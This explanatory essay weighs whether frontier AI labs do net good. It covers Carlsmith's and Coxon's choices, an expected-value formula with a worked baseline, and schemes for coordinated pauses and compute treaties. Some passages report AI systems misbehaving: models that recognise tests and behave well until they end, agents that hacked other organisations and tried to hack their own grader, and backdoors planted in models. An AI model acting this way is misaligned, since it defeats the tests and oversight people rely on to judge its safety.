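# How the expected value of frontier AI labs depends on halts, timelines and counterfactuals

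## What is being judged, and by whom?

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The 2024 revision of 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. Most of these companies are building AI despite having said publicly that it might cause a catastrophe. Well-informed people have reached opposite conclusions about whether a lab that takes the danger seriously should build AI, and whether a person who takes it seriously should work at a frontier lab.

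Two of them did so over the same company within a year. Joe Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would start at Anthropic in mid-November to help design the "constitution" for Claude, its AI model, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. In the same post, he gave a double-digit percentage probability that this kind of technology destroys humanity's entire future, and wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important part in that outcome.

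Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic.

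Carlsmith and Coxon both thought the danger very large, so its size does not explain why Carlsmith joined and Coxon left. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), stayed in his post even though he publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Coxon and Carlsmith also had quite different jobs. Coxon had been making models more capable, while Carlsmith was going to write down how a model ought to behave, so someone could approve of Coxon leaving and Carlsmith joining without contradiction.

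### The terms of the argument

"Catastrophe" here means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. It excludes job losses, fraud and even very deadly accidents from which humanity recovers. People who estimate its probability are often answering slightly different questions. Carlsmith's estimate has no deadline, while Hubinger's covers ten years. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, but at 10 percent when asked specifically about that happening through loss of control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one route to such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. People evidently don't hold these estimates firmly, so it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 10 percent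 and 15 percent.

The **expected value** of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 90 − 100, or −10, so it is a bad bet even though it wins nine times in ten. Frontier AI has the same structure with much larger stakes, which is why tiny changes in probability get so much attention. With some eight billion people alive, raising the chance of extinction by one thousandth of a percentage point adds 80,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

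The expected value of a lab's or an employee's participation depends on how the outcome differs from the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened had they not taken part. Carlsmith compares the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the version without it. In a footnote, he adds a caution that people often skip in such comparisons: one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Some might be at OpenAI, and others might be in government or at a university.

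Inside a lab, **capabilities work** makes AI systems more powerful, for instance by training larger models, improving their design or finding better data. **Safety work** makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, for instance by studying whether a model is deceiving its users, testing it for dangerous skills or protecting it from theft. The two overlap. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, and it has helped them control models. It has also arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people ask is a far better product.

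**Race dynamics** are the pressures that make each competitor move faster, and take less care, than it would alone. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that falling behind harms a company so much that every frontier company spends too little on safety, and he does not blame any one firm. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and they are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone at once.

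### Three questions that people run together

"Is Anthropic good?" sounds like one question. It contains at least three, and different people have to answer them.

*Is the world better because the lab exists?* The answer depends on everything the lab has caused so far, including what its rivals did in response. The founders made their decision years ago, but the answer still matters to anyone who is thinking of funding a lab, founding another one or writing the law that governs labs.

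*Should the lab push the frontier now?* Executives and boards face this question with every new model, and regulators can decide it for them. The question is about the lab's next step. A lab could stop training stronger systems and carry on with research or public advocacy, and Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should do that, whatever its rivals do. A stop by one lab while its rivals continue is called a unilateral pause, and Anthropic has recently become less willing to promise one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin. The complaints include a new version of the company's safety policy, which drops its earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". A reader could accept both complaints and still think the world is better off with Anthropic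 in it.

*Should this person take this job?* This is an individual's choice, and it depends on what the work is, who would otherwise do it and what else the person could do. Carlsmith judges Anthropic to be good in expectation, with less confidence than he would like, but he denies that this settles whether he should work there. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that some roles are so directly aimed at reducing risk that a person can do good in them even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

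It can be right for a lab to keep operating even if it should never have been founded. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 10 percent without a certain lab, but its founding attracted investors and spurred competitors, raising the chance to 12 percent. Leaving aside every benefit of AI, the world would have been better off had the lab never opened. Suppose also that if it stopped today, its customers and best researchers would move to a more careless rival, raising the chance to 12.5 percent. In that case, the lab should not stop.

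Suppose this lab makes offers to an engineer and a security specialist. The engineer would make its training runs more efficient and bring the next model forward by a few weeks. The security specialist would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If bringing the model forward slightly increases the risk and protecting the weights slightly reduces it, the engineer should decline and the security specialist should accept.

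The example also works in reverse. If stopping would persuade this lab's rivals to stop too, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 9 percent, the lab ought to stop. The security specialist may still be right to work there as long as it refuses to stop. Nobody can infer whether the specialist should work there from a judgment about the founders, although much of the public argument relies on that inference.

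### Who holds which view

Those who defend participation (a lab's choice to build frontier systems, or a person's choice to work for such a lab) usually start from the claim that others will build advanced AI regardless. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote on X that companies keep developing AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reports. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning in much the same terms and called it hubristic, in a thread that the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi printed at length. Defenders also argue that a lab at the frontier can study the most capable systems, warn the world about them and set practices that its rivals copy. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones the following year.

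At the other extreme, some critics think that no one should work at these companies, or at least that no one should speed up AI while there is no plan for making it safe. Some of them criticize the lab with the best reputation most sharply. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried and holds this against the company, because if even they are building AI, it looks acceptable for anyone to do so. Rob Miles, who was debating Shapira, took a middle position. He considered Anthropic well placed to handle the safety problem but would still have preferred that nobody advance towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human).

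Careers advisers mostly refuse to give a general answer. The 80,000 Hours guide opens with the recommendation "it's complicated". It advises people to avoid most jobs at frontier labs, including those in sales, fundraising and communications, unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal, but it counts some safety, security and policy jobs among the most valuable a person could hold.

Others reject the starting point because they think the risk is low or manageable and the benefits are large. In their view, working at a frontier lab needs no more justification than working at a hospital. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy in 2025, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. According to Albergotti, Sacks thinks the technology is improving gradually in a competitive market and that the predictions of doom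 have already been proved wrong. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that after Coxon's resignation Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, admired his courage but condemned forecasts of armageddon as irresponsible. Huang disagrees with Coxon about how dangerous AI is, while Carlsmith disagrees with him about what follows from the danger.

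Almost everyone in this argument has a stake in its outcome. In the LessWrong comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith conceded that owning Anthropic shares would give him a real conflict of interest, and said he planned to accept them for the time being. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares had fully vested, but he kept a stake in OpenAI, which he later promised to give to safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. Nvidia sells chips to the industry. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they are a good reason to give more weight to claims that an outsider can check than to the sincerity of whoever makes them.

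### The three disputed premises

Among people who accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic, much of the quarrel comes down to three claims of fact.

One disputed premise, about politics, is that governments and companies could bring about a coordinated halt in time for it to matter. A coordinated halt is a stop or long slowdown of frontier development that binds all the leading developers. An agreement between American labs that left out their Chinese competitors would not qualify, and neither would a promise that any signatory could drop when it became burdensome. Coxon was optimistic about agreements on pace between American labs but much less optimistic about preventing a global race. The premise matters to the labs' usual defence, that others will build the technology anyway, because that defence assumes nobody can stop them.

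Another claim, about the past, is that labs founded in the name of safety have made dangerous AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. They could have done so through their own research and products (direct acceleration) or by provoking rivals, investors and governments into moving faster (induced acceleration). A lab might have caused little direct acceleration but a great deal of the induced kind. Even if the claim were settled, it would still be unclear how much harm an earlier arrival does. 80,000 Hours notes that slowing down now might make progress faster and more abrupt later, because the world's stock of computing power would keep growing in the meantime.

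The remaining premise is about substitution, and it differs for labs and employees. For a lab, the claim is that if it closed or had never opened, others would have filled its place with systems at least as dangerous. For an employee, the claim is that someone else would do much the same work if the employee turned the job down, which people in this debate call replaceability. Either claim can be true without the other. A company may be easy to replace because its rivals are only months behind, while one of its researchers is hard to replace because few people can do her work. Or a company may be one that no one else would have founded, even though each of its jobs attracts many equally able applicants.

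## How can a lab's expected value be calculated?

A short formula can combine the premises about halts, acceleration and substitution to estimate how much a lab changes the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe. It covers the lab as a whole, not individual employees, and counts only whether catastrophe happens. Nobody knows the inputs well enough to judge a real company with it, but it shows how much a disagreement about one fact should change the judgment.

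### Deriving the formula

Start with the world in which the lab never existed. Let h be the probability that a coordinated halt happens in that world, and let p_h be the probability of catastrophe even so. Some risk remains because a halt might collapse, because someone might evade it, or because people might resume development before they know how to do it safely. If there is no halt, developers carry on competing and the probability of catastrophe is the race risk, p_r. The chance of avoiding catastrophe without the lab is the average of the two cases, each weighted by its probability:

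h(1 − p_h) + (1 − h)(1 − p_r)

Now add the lab. It may change the probability of a halt, for instance by campaigning for one, or by reassuring governments that careful people have the matter in hand. Call this change Δh ("delta h"), which is negative if the lab makes a halt less likely. The lab may also change how dangerous the race is. Let G be the amount by which it lowers the race risk, so that a negative G means a more dangerous race. The chance of avoiding catastrophe with the lab is:

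(h + Δh)(1 − p_h) + (1 − h − Δh)(1 − p_r + G)

Subtracting the chance without the lab from the chance with it gives the lab's effect:

**Δh(p_r − p_h) + (1 − h − Δh)G**

The halt term, Δh(p_r − p_h), multiplies the probability that the lab shifts from a race to a halt by the difference in risk between them. The race term, (1 − h − Δh)G, multiplies the lab's effect on the race by the probability that the race continues. If a halt were certain, the race term would be zero, however much safer or more dangerous the lab made the race.

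G is itself a sum:

**G = s + wd − ak**

The variable s is the reduction in race risk that comes from the lab's safety work and example. In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky described three ways a frontier company can achieve this. (He had joined Anthropic earlier that year to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI.) A company can work on a safety measure until it is cheap enough for competitors to adopt. It can attract staff by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to do the same. It can also publish what it learns about how powerful models behave, which may help even if no rival changes anything.

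The size of s depends heavily on the other companies. Karnofsky imagined ten companies with similar models, a few of which have made theirs impossible to steal. A hostile state would steal from one of the others, so the protection does little good until all ten have it. Protection against sabotage helps even when only some companies have it. If an attacker has planted backdoors (hidden means of controlling a model) at seven of the ten, the world can still rely on AI from the other three. A lab acting alone can therefore add to s by preventing sabotage, but it adds very little by preventing theft.

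The product wd is the expected reduction in risk from the lab taking the lead from a less careful one. Here w is the added chance that this lab, rather than the less careful one, is ahead when AI becomes dangerous, and d is the difference in risk between those two outcomes. If the lab overtakes an equally careful rival, d is zero, so wd is zero too.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that a careful leader would make much difference, because the least careful company might still release an AI that its rivals couldn't contain, and a terrorist could seek out the model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins, much as the police generally contain criminals despite having to follow more rules. He accepted that it would be a real problem if the irresponsible companies were ahead. His reply is a reasonable starting point, but it relies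 on the history of conflicts between humans, and there is no comparable record for AI.

Karnofsky discussed a more pessimistic view in connection with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. On this view, safety measures make almost no difference until they pass a critical threshold. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand it and failed. For someone who holds this view and thinks every lab is far below the threshold, s and d are both close to zero. G is then roughly −ak, and any lab that makes the race riskier by bringing AI forward does harm, even if its staff are sincere.

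In that last product, a is the number of months by which the lab brings dangerous AI forward, counting both direct and induced acceleration, and k is the race risk that each month adds. People dispute a because nobody can observe when rivals would have moved without the lab. They dispute k because an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research but might also make progress less abrupt.

### An illustrative baseline

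The values below are illustrative. They come from no survey or forecast and describe no actual lab.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_r | Race risk: probability of catastrophe without a coordinated halt | 0.30 |
| p_h | Probability of catastrophe after a coordinated halt | 0.10 |
| h | Probability of a coordinated halt without the lab | 0.05 |
| Δh | Lab's effect on the probability of a halt | −0.005 |
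| s | Race risk removed by the lab's safety work and example | 0.005 |
| w | Added chance that this lab leads instead of a less careful one | 0.10 |
| d | Difference in risk between those two leaders | 0.05 |
| a | Months by which the lab brings dangerous AI forward | 3 |
| k | Race risk added per month of acceleration | 0.002 |

The lab's effect on the race comes first:

G = 0.005 + (0.10 × 0.05) − (3 × 0.002) = 0.005 + 0.005 − 0.006 = +0.004

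The halt term is −0.005 × (0.30 − 0.10), or −0.001. The race term is (1 − 0.05 + 0.005) × 0.004, or 0.955 × 0.004, which is about +0.0038. They sum to about +0.0028, so the lab raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 0.28 percentage points. Overall risk falls from 29 percent to about 28.7 percent.

If the catastrophe were extinction, that reduction in risk would mean more than 22 million fewer expected deaths among people now alive. But the reduction is very small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The five-point gap between the two answers in the AI Impacts survey is almost eighteen times the lab's whole effect.

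If k is 0.003 instead of 0.002, the acceleration subtracts 0.009, G drops to 0.001, and the total falls just below zero. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the extra chance of catastrophe per month is 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. If s, w and a could each be half or double their baseline values, the lab's effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe ranges from about −0.8 to about +1.5 percentage points. A factor of two is a modest allowance for quantities that nobody has measured, so the baseline total is positive because of the numbers chosen and isn't evidence in favour of any lab.

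The overall level of danger matters less than one might expect. Raising the race risk, p_r, from 0.30 to 0.50 with everything else fixed only reduces the lab's benefit from 0.28 to 0.18 percentage points. The benefit depends largely on what the lab changes, and people with the same p_r can disagree widely about that.

### How people reach verdicts in practice

Carlsmith's argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* has a similar structure, though he doesn't use a formula. He thinks frontier companies are well placed to take certain valuable actions and that Anthropic is unusually likely to take them. He judges that the benefits of these actions outweigh the harm Anthropic does by worsening the race, making AI arrive sooner and contributing to risky development.

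A footnote lists the actions. Some belong under s: setting good industry practices, doing alignment research on frontier models and sharing the results, and switching to a large amount of automated alignment research at the right time. Others could also change Δh. They include advocating the right regulation and pauses, showing the world frightening behaviour in models, explaining the technical situation to decision-makers, and "freaking out at the right time".

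A lab that did all of this well might make a halt more likely, rather than slightly less likely as in the baseline. In the same footnote, though, Carlsmith is wary of stories in which Anthropic takes such actions at a heavy cost to its business. His warning applies especially to the actions that would raise Δh, because supporting a pause could be very costly for a company that sells frontier AI.

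His comparison of the AI industry with and without Anthropic is a way to estimate the formula's result in one step. He doesn't have to put a number on each input, but mistakes about the counterfactual become hard to notice. One such mistake is to include in s research that the lab's staff would have done elsewhere. If they would have produced half the benefit in the baseline s elsewhere, the true s is 0.0025, and the lab's total effect falls from 0.28 to about 0.04 percentage points.

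The same correction applies to acceleration, because some of Anthropic's engineers would have sped up OpenAI or Google DeepMind instead. If half of the three months of acceleration would have happened anyway, a falls to 1.5 and the total rises back to about 0.33 points. Carlsmith raises staffing mainly as a worry that Anthropic may have hired too many of the people who care about safety, and he counts this among the arguments that the company might do more harm than good. He adds that this is also a reason why imagining the current AI landscape without Anthropic might be misleading.

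The estimate also depends on whether the comparison is with a world where Anthropic disappears today or one where it never existed. Any investment and competition it has already provoked would remain in the first world but not in the second, so *a* should include past acceleration only when the comparison is with the second. Two people who hold all the same beliefs about the facts could therefore give opposite answers because they chose different comparisons.

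Karnofsky considered a larger subtraction, in which everyone in the world who shares his view of the danger stays away from AI companies. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but he told 80,000 Hours that the withdrawal would be bad on balance. In the formula's terms, he thinks a is small for the whole group and the group's contribution to s and wd is larger. He acknowledged that he was not a neutral party, and he supplied no numbers that an outsider could check.

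Few people have put a number on a lab's net value, and those who have were guessing. In one forum thread, a participant proposed scoring labs by their influence on the future per dollar spent, with the worst lab at −100, a lab half as bad at −50, and a good lab above zero. A commenter replied that if an average company scores −100, Anthropic scores −75. The commenter believed that Anthropic makes things worse on balance by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. The commenter also saw a significant chance, though below 50 percent, that Anthropic would be the most harmful company, because its attention to safety might create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation.

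On the commenter's scale, −100 is the harm done by a dollar of spending at an average AI company, so −75 means that a dollar spent by Anthropic does three quarters as much harm. The score can't be converted into a change in the chance of catastrophe without an estimate of how much harm an average company's dollar does. It also leaves out how much a company spends. If a company scores −75 but spends twice the average, it does one and a half times as much harm in total as an average company.

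It is also unclear whether the −75 already accounts for what would have happened to the money otherwise. If it does, the commenter is simply saying that Anthropic is harmful. If it doesn't, Anthropic's net effect depends on where the money would have gone. A dollar Anthropic takes from an average AI company improves matters by 25, while a dollar it takes from something harmless makes matters worse by 75, so Anthropic would break even if three quarters of its money would otherwise have gone to average AI companies and the rest to something harmless. Someone could accept both of the commenter's figures and still defend Anthropic by arguing that the share from AI companies is higher.

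### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out **benefits other than survival**. If a lab brings AI forward by three months and AI cures diseases, patients get those cures three months sooner, but the formula counts only the added risk. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely will find this a serious omission. Carlsmith does not think such benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. He suspects this holds even for someone entirely selfish, who would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research improved. But his argument is about whether to build superintelligence at all, so it doesn't show that the benefits are too small to matter when a lab changes the risk by a fraction of a percentage point.

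**Misuse and concentration of power** are also largely missing. Catastrophe, in the sense used here, requires humans to lose control, so it excludes a terrorist using AI to kill a hundred million people or a small group using AI to become the permanent government of the world. Including these outcomes would make it harder to determine whether an effect is good or bad, as well as how large it is. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pointed out that having fewer, more tightly controlled AI projects probably helps against AI systems that pursue their own goals. Spreading AI widely, however, helps against people who want to seize power. A higher w might therefore reduce the chance of an AI takeover while giving one company's leaders a dangerous amount of power.

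The inputs are linked, although the formula allows each to vary alone. Karnofsky argues that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company that competes at the frontier. If he is right, a lab can't have the s he describes, or a sizeable w, without some a. A defender who doubles w should therefore explain how the lab gets ahead without speeding anything up. If a critic wants a to be zero, they should say how much of s would remain.

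The value of s should also vary with the race risk. Removing half a percentage point would halve a risk of 1 percent but only slightly reduce a risk of 30 percent. Safety research could lower p_h too, since researchers could use the results during a halt. The formula ignores this, so it undervalues the research in worlds where a halt happens. The error is small with h at 0.05, but it grows as a halt becomes more likely.

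Most of the inputs also have an **uncertain sign**. Safety work can backfire. Alignment research, in Karnofsky's example, might draw people away from a better approach or persuade them that they have solved a problem they haven't. Alignment research could also help some group control its AI more reliably and then use it to take power. When Wiblin asked how confident a person could be that a given project does more good than harm, Karnofsky said barely above 50 percent for effects on the very long-run future. Wiblin thought 60 percent was realistic for some kinds of safety and security work over the next few decades, and Karnofsky agreed that this was more reasonable for a smaller aim.

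These probabilities greatly reduce s. Suppose that a lab's safety work will change the race risk by one percentage point, but the direction is uncertain. If there is a 60 percent chance that the work reduces the risk, the expected value of s is 0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.002. This is less than half the baseline of 0.005, and it brings the lab's total effect to roughly zero. If the chance is 51 percent, s is only 0.0002 and the total is clearly negative. The chance would have to be 75 percent for s to equal the baseline.

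The same doubt applies to k, which is negative if an earlier arrival makes AI safer, and to Δh, since a lab could either encourage or discourage a halt. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that confidence should rise with the number of projects, because mistakes in different directions partly cancel out. This is a fair reason to be more optimistic about the field of AI safety than about any one project. It is a weaker reason for optimism about a single lab, because the lab's projects all depend on the assumption that being at the frontier is worth the downsides, and if that assumption is mistaken, the error won't cancel out.

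## How feasible is a coordinated halt?

The baseline calculation set h, the probability of a coordinated halt, at 0.05, which was a guess. The events of 2026 are a better guide, though some make a halt look more likely and others less. By December the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly asked for limits on how fast AI advances, though not for a halt, and both companies had held back some of their own work. The United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither government had offered to slow down.

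### Four kinds of halt

A call to pause AI could mean any of these arrangements:

| Kind of halt | Who must agree | What would stop | How others might notice a breach | What makes cheating tempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | One lab's leadership | That lab's training runs, releases or use of AI in its own research | Leaks, whistleblowers, outside evaluators inside the lab | Rivals win customers and staff while the lab waits |
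| Agreement among labs | Every leading lab | The same activities at all of them | A shared auditor, evaluators in each lab, whistleblowers | A lab that continues in secret pulls ahead of those that stopped |
| National order | One government | Training, internal use and release on its territory | Inspections and compulsory reports | Companies can move abroad, and the government may relent if a foreign rival catches up |
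| International treaty | At least the United States and China, and in time any state with enough chips | Large training runs everywhere | Chip and energy tracking, inspections, spying | A state with a hidden project could gain a military and economic lead |

Only a treaty, or matching orders from every government with a leading developer on its territory, would count as a coordinated halt here. The other arrangements could be steps towards one.

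It also matters which activities stop. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that only withheld its models could still use them to build their successors, so a ban on new releases would not stop recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, no human would take part. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

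An agreement to halt has to rely mostly on a high chance of discovering violations, because no regulator is likely to impose a fine as large as the value of leading in AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a lab that signed the agreement, and that the lab keeps this gain even if it is caught. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, cheating is profitable unless the penalty exceeds $50 billion, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If inspectors have an 80 percent chance of discovering the run, the penalty only has to exceed $12.5 billion.

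Inspections also reassure honest labs that their rivals are complying. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Without that knowledge, a lab might abandon a pause that every other lab is observing.

Unilateral promises are especially hard to check, because the lab usually decides for itself when they apply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to human-level AI first. OpenAI would judge whether a rival fitted that description. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that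 nobody could build AI safely. An outsider could not show that Anthropic had broken this promise without knowing what its leaders believed.

### A pause triggered by a failed test

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in detail how an agreement among labs could start and end. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation usually known as GovAI. In their scheme, a bad test result at one company stops work at all of them:

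1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing research that would help others build one.
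3. The other developers learn of the result and stop the same activities. The news could come from the developer itself or from an auditor that they all use.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the developers have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure alone. They could agree in advance on the conditions for a pause. They could each sign a contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if a model from any of the auditor's clients fails its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes and outside investigators with the right to read documents and interview staff, but the purely voluntary version depends by default on developers' goodwill.

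The first practical difficulty is defining when a model "fails". Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold, because stopping several companies is a drastic step, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. They leave others to set the threshold. They also don't specify how similar two models must be for one's failure to halt the other, and a company with a profitable model would have a strong reason to dispute the similarity. Developers also can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, so participants would have to stop releasing frontier models that way.

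The legal difficulty is competition law (antitrust law in the US), which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. A joint promise not to train or release a model looks a lot like such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes real concern inside the labs that working together on safety would attract regulators' scrutiny. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

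Alaga and Schuett think an independent auditor could avoid some of the problem, because the warning to stop would come from the auditor rather than a competitor. A law would probably avoid more of it, because each company would be obeying a regulator instead of making a deal with rivals. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

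The summer of 2026 was an informal trial of step 3. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had hacked into other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A scheme like GovAI's, with hacking among its tests, could have stopped all four companies after OpenAI's disclosure. Instead, each company decided for itself. OpenAI paused some of its training, while Google launched four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

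### A treaty that limits computing power

A treaty between rivals needs something inspectors can count, and the usual candidate is computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from only a few manufacturers. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to these chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap with the United States. He was arguing for export controls, but having so few suppliers would also help inspectors.

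OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) outlined how such a treaty might work. The leading developers would agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. An international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would find these projects by tracking chips and energy use, and could then inspect their systems, require audits, limit deployment and set security requirements. Companies would first adopt the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would follow.

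An example shows why the size of a project matters. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for American developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in training, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Suppose a treaty forbade runs of that size, and that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A forbidden run then takes:

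10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

A data centre with 10,000 chips could finish in 29 days, but it would be hard to hide. A secret site with 500 chips would need about 19 months, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find it.

But the threshold would not work for long. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years the secret site could train an equally capable model in 72 days. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold and searching smaller sites. Anthropic foresaw this and proposed in June that the thresholds be reviewed every year and eventually replaced with tests of capability. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for, because the same data centre can serve customers and train models at different times.

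People also disagree about who should run the inspections. The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations General Assembly to start a process on verification before the next big jump in AI capability, drawing on decades of arms control between countries that distrusted each other. It would also give the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting standards. Such a body might have more legitimacy than a group of democracies, but involving more governments would probably slow agreement.

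### Should a pause wait for a warning?

GovAI's scheme is a conditional pause, in which developers stop only after a model fails a test. Others want developers to stop immediately, before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

Those who prefer to pause later point out that safety researchers would have more powerful models to study during the pause. A conditional pause is also easier to agree on, since no company has to give up anything today and most people accept that nobody should build a system known to be very dangerous. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

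The case for stopping immediately rests on the weakness of the tests. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted that models would become more aware of being tested and that today's main methods of checking alignment would get worse. A model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Pachocki also expected new capabilities that he could not name and that OpenAI might not be testing for. Testing can also do damage. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were also trying to hack into the system that was grading them.

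Another reason for urgency is that governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, so if they begin only after a model has failed, they may finish too late. This is a good argument for starting negotiations and training inspectors now, but it doesn't show that developers must stop in the meantime, because governments could agree today on a pause that begins later. The doubts about testing are harder to answer, because an agreement is useless if the tests never trigger it.

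If an immediate pause runs for a fixed time and safety research makes little progress, the same danger returns when the pause ends, possibly with more chips available. Its supporters therefore have to explain what would allow it to end, and their explanation usually involves some kind of test.

### What the companies did in 2026

In July, employees of frontier labs published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on one kind of training for models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

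Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his September essay, which proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

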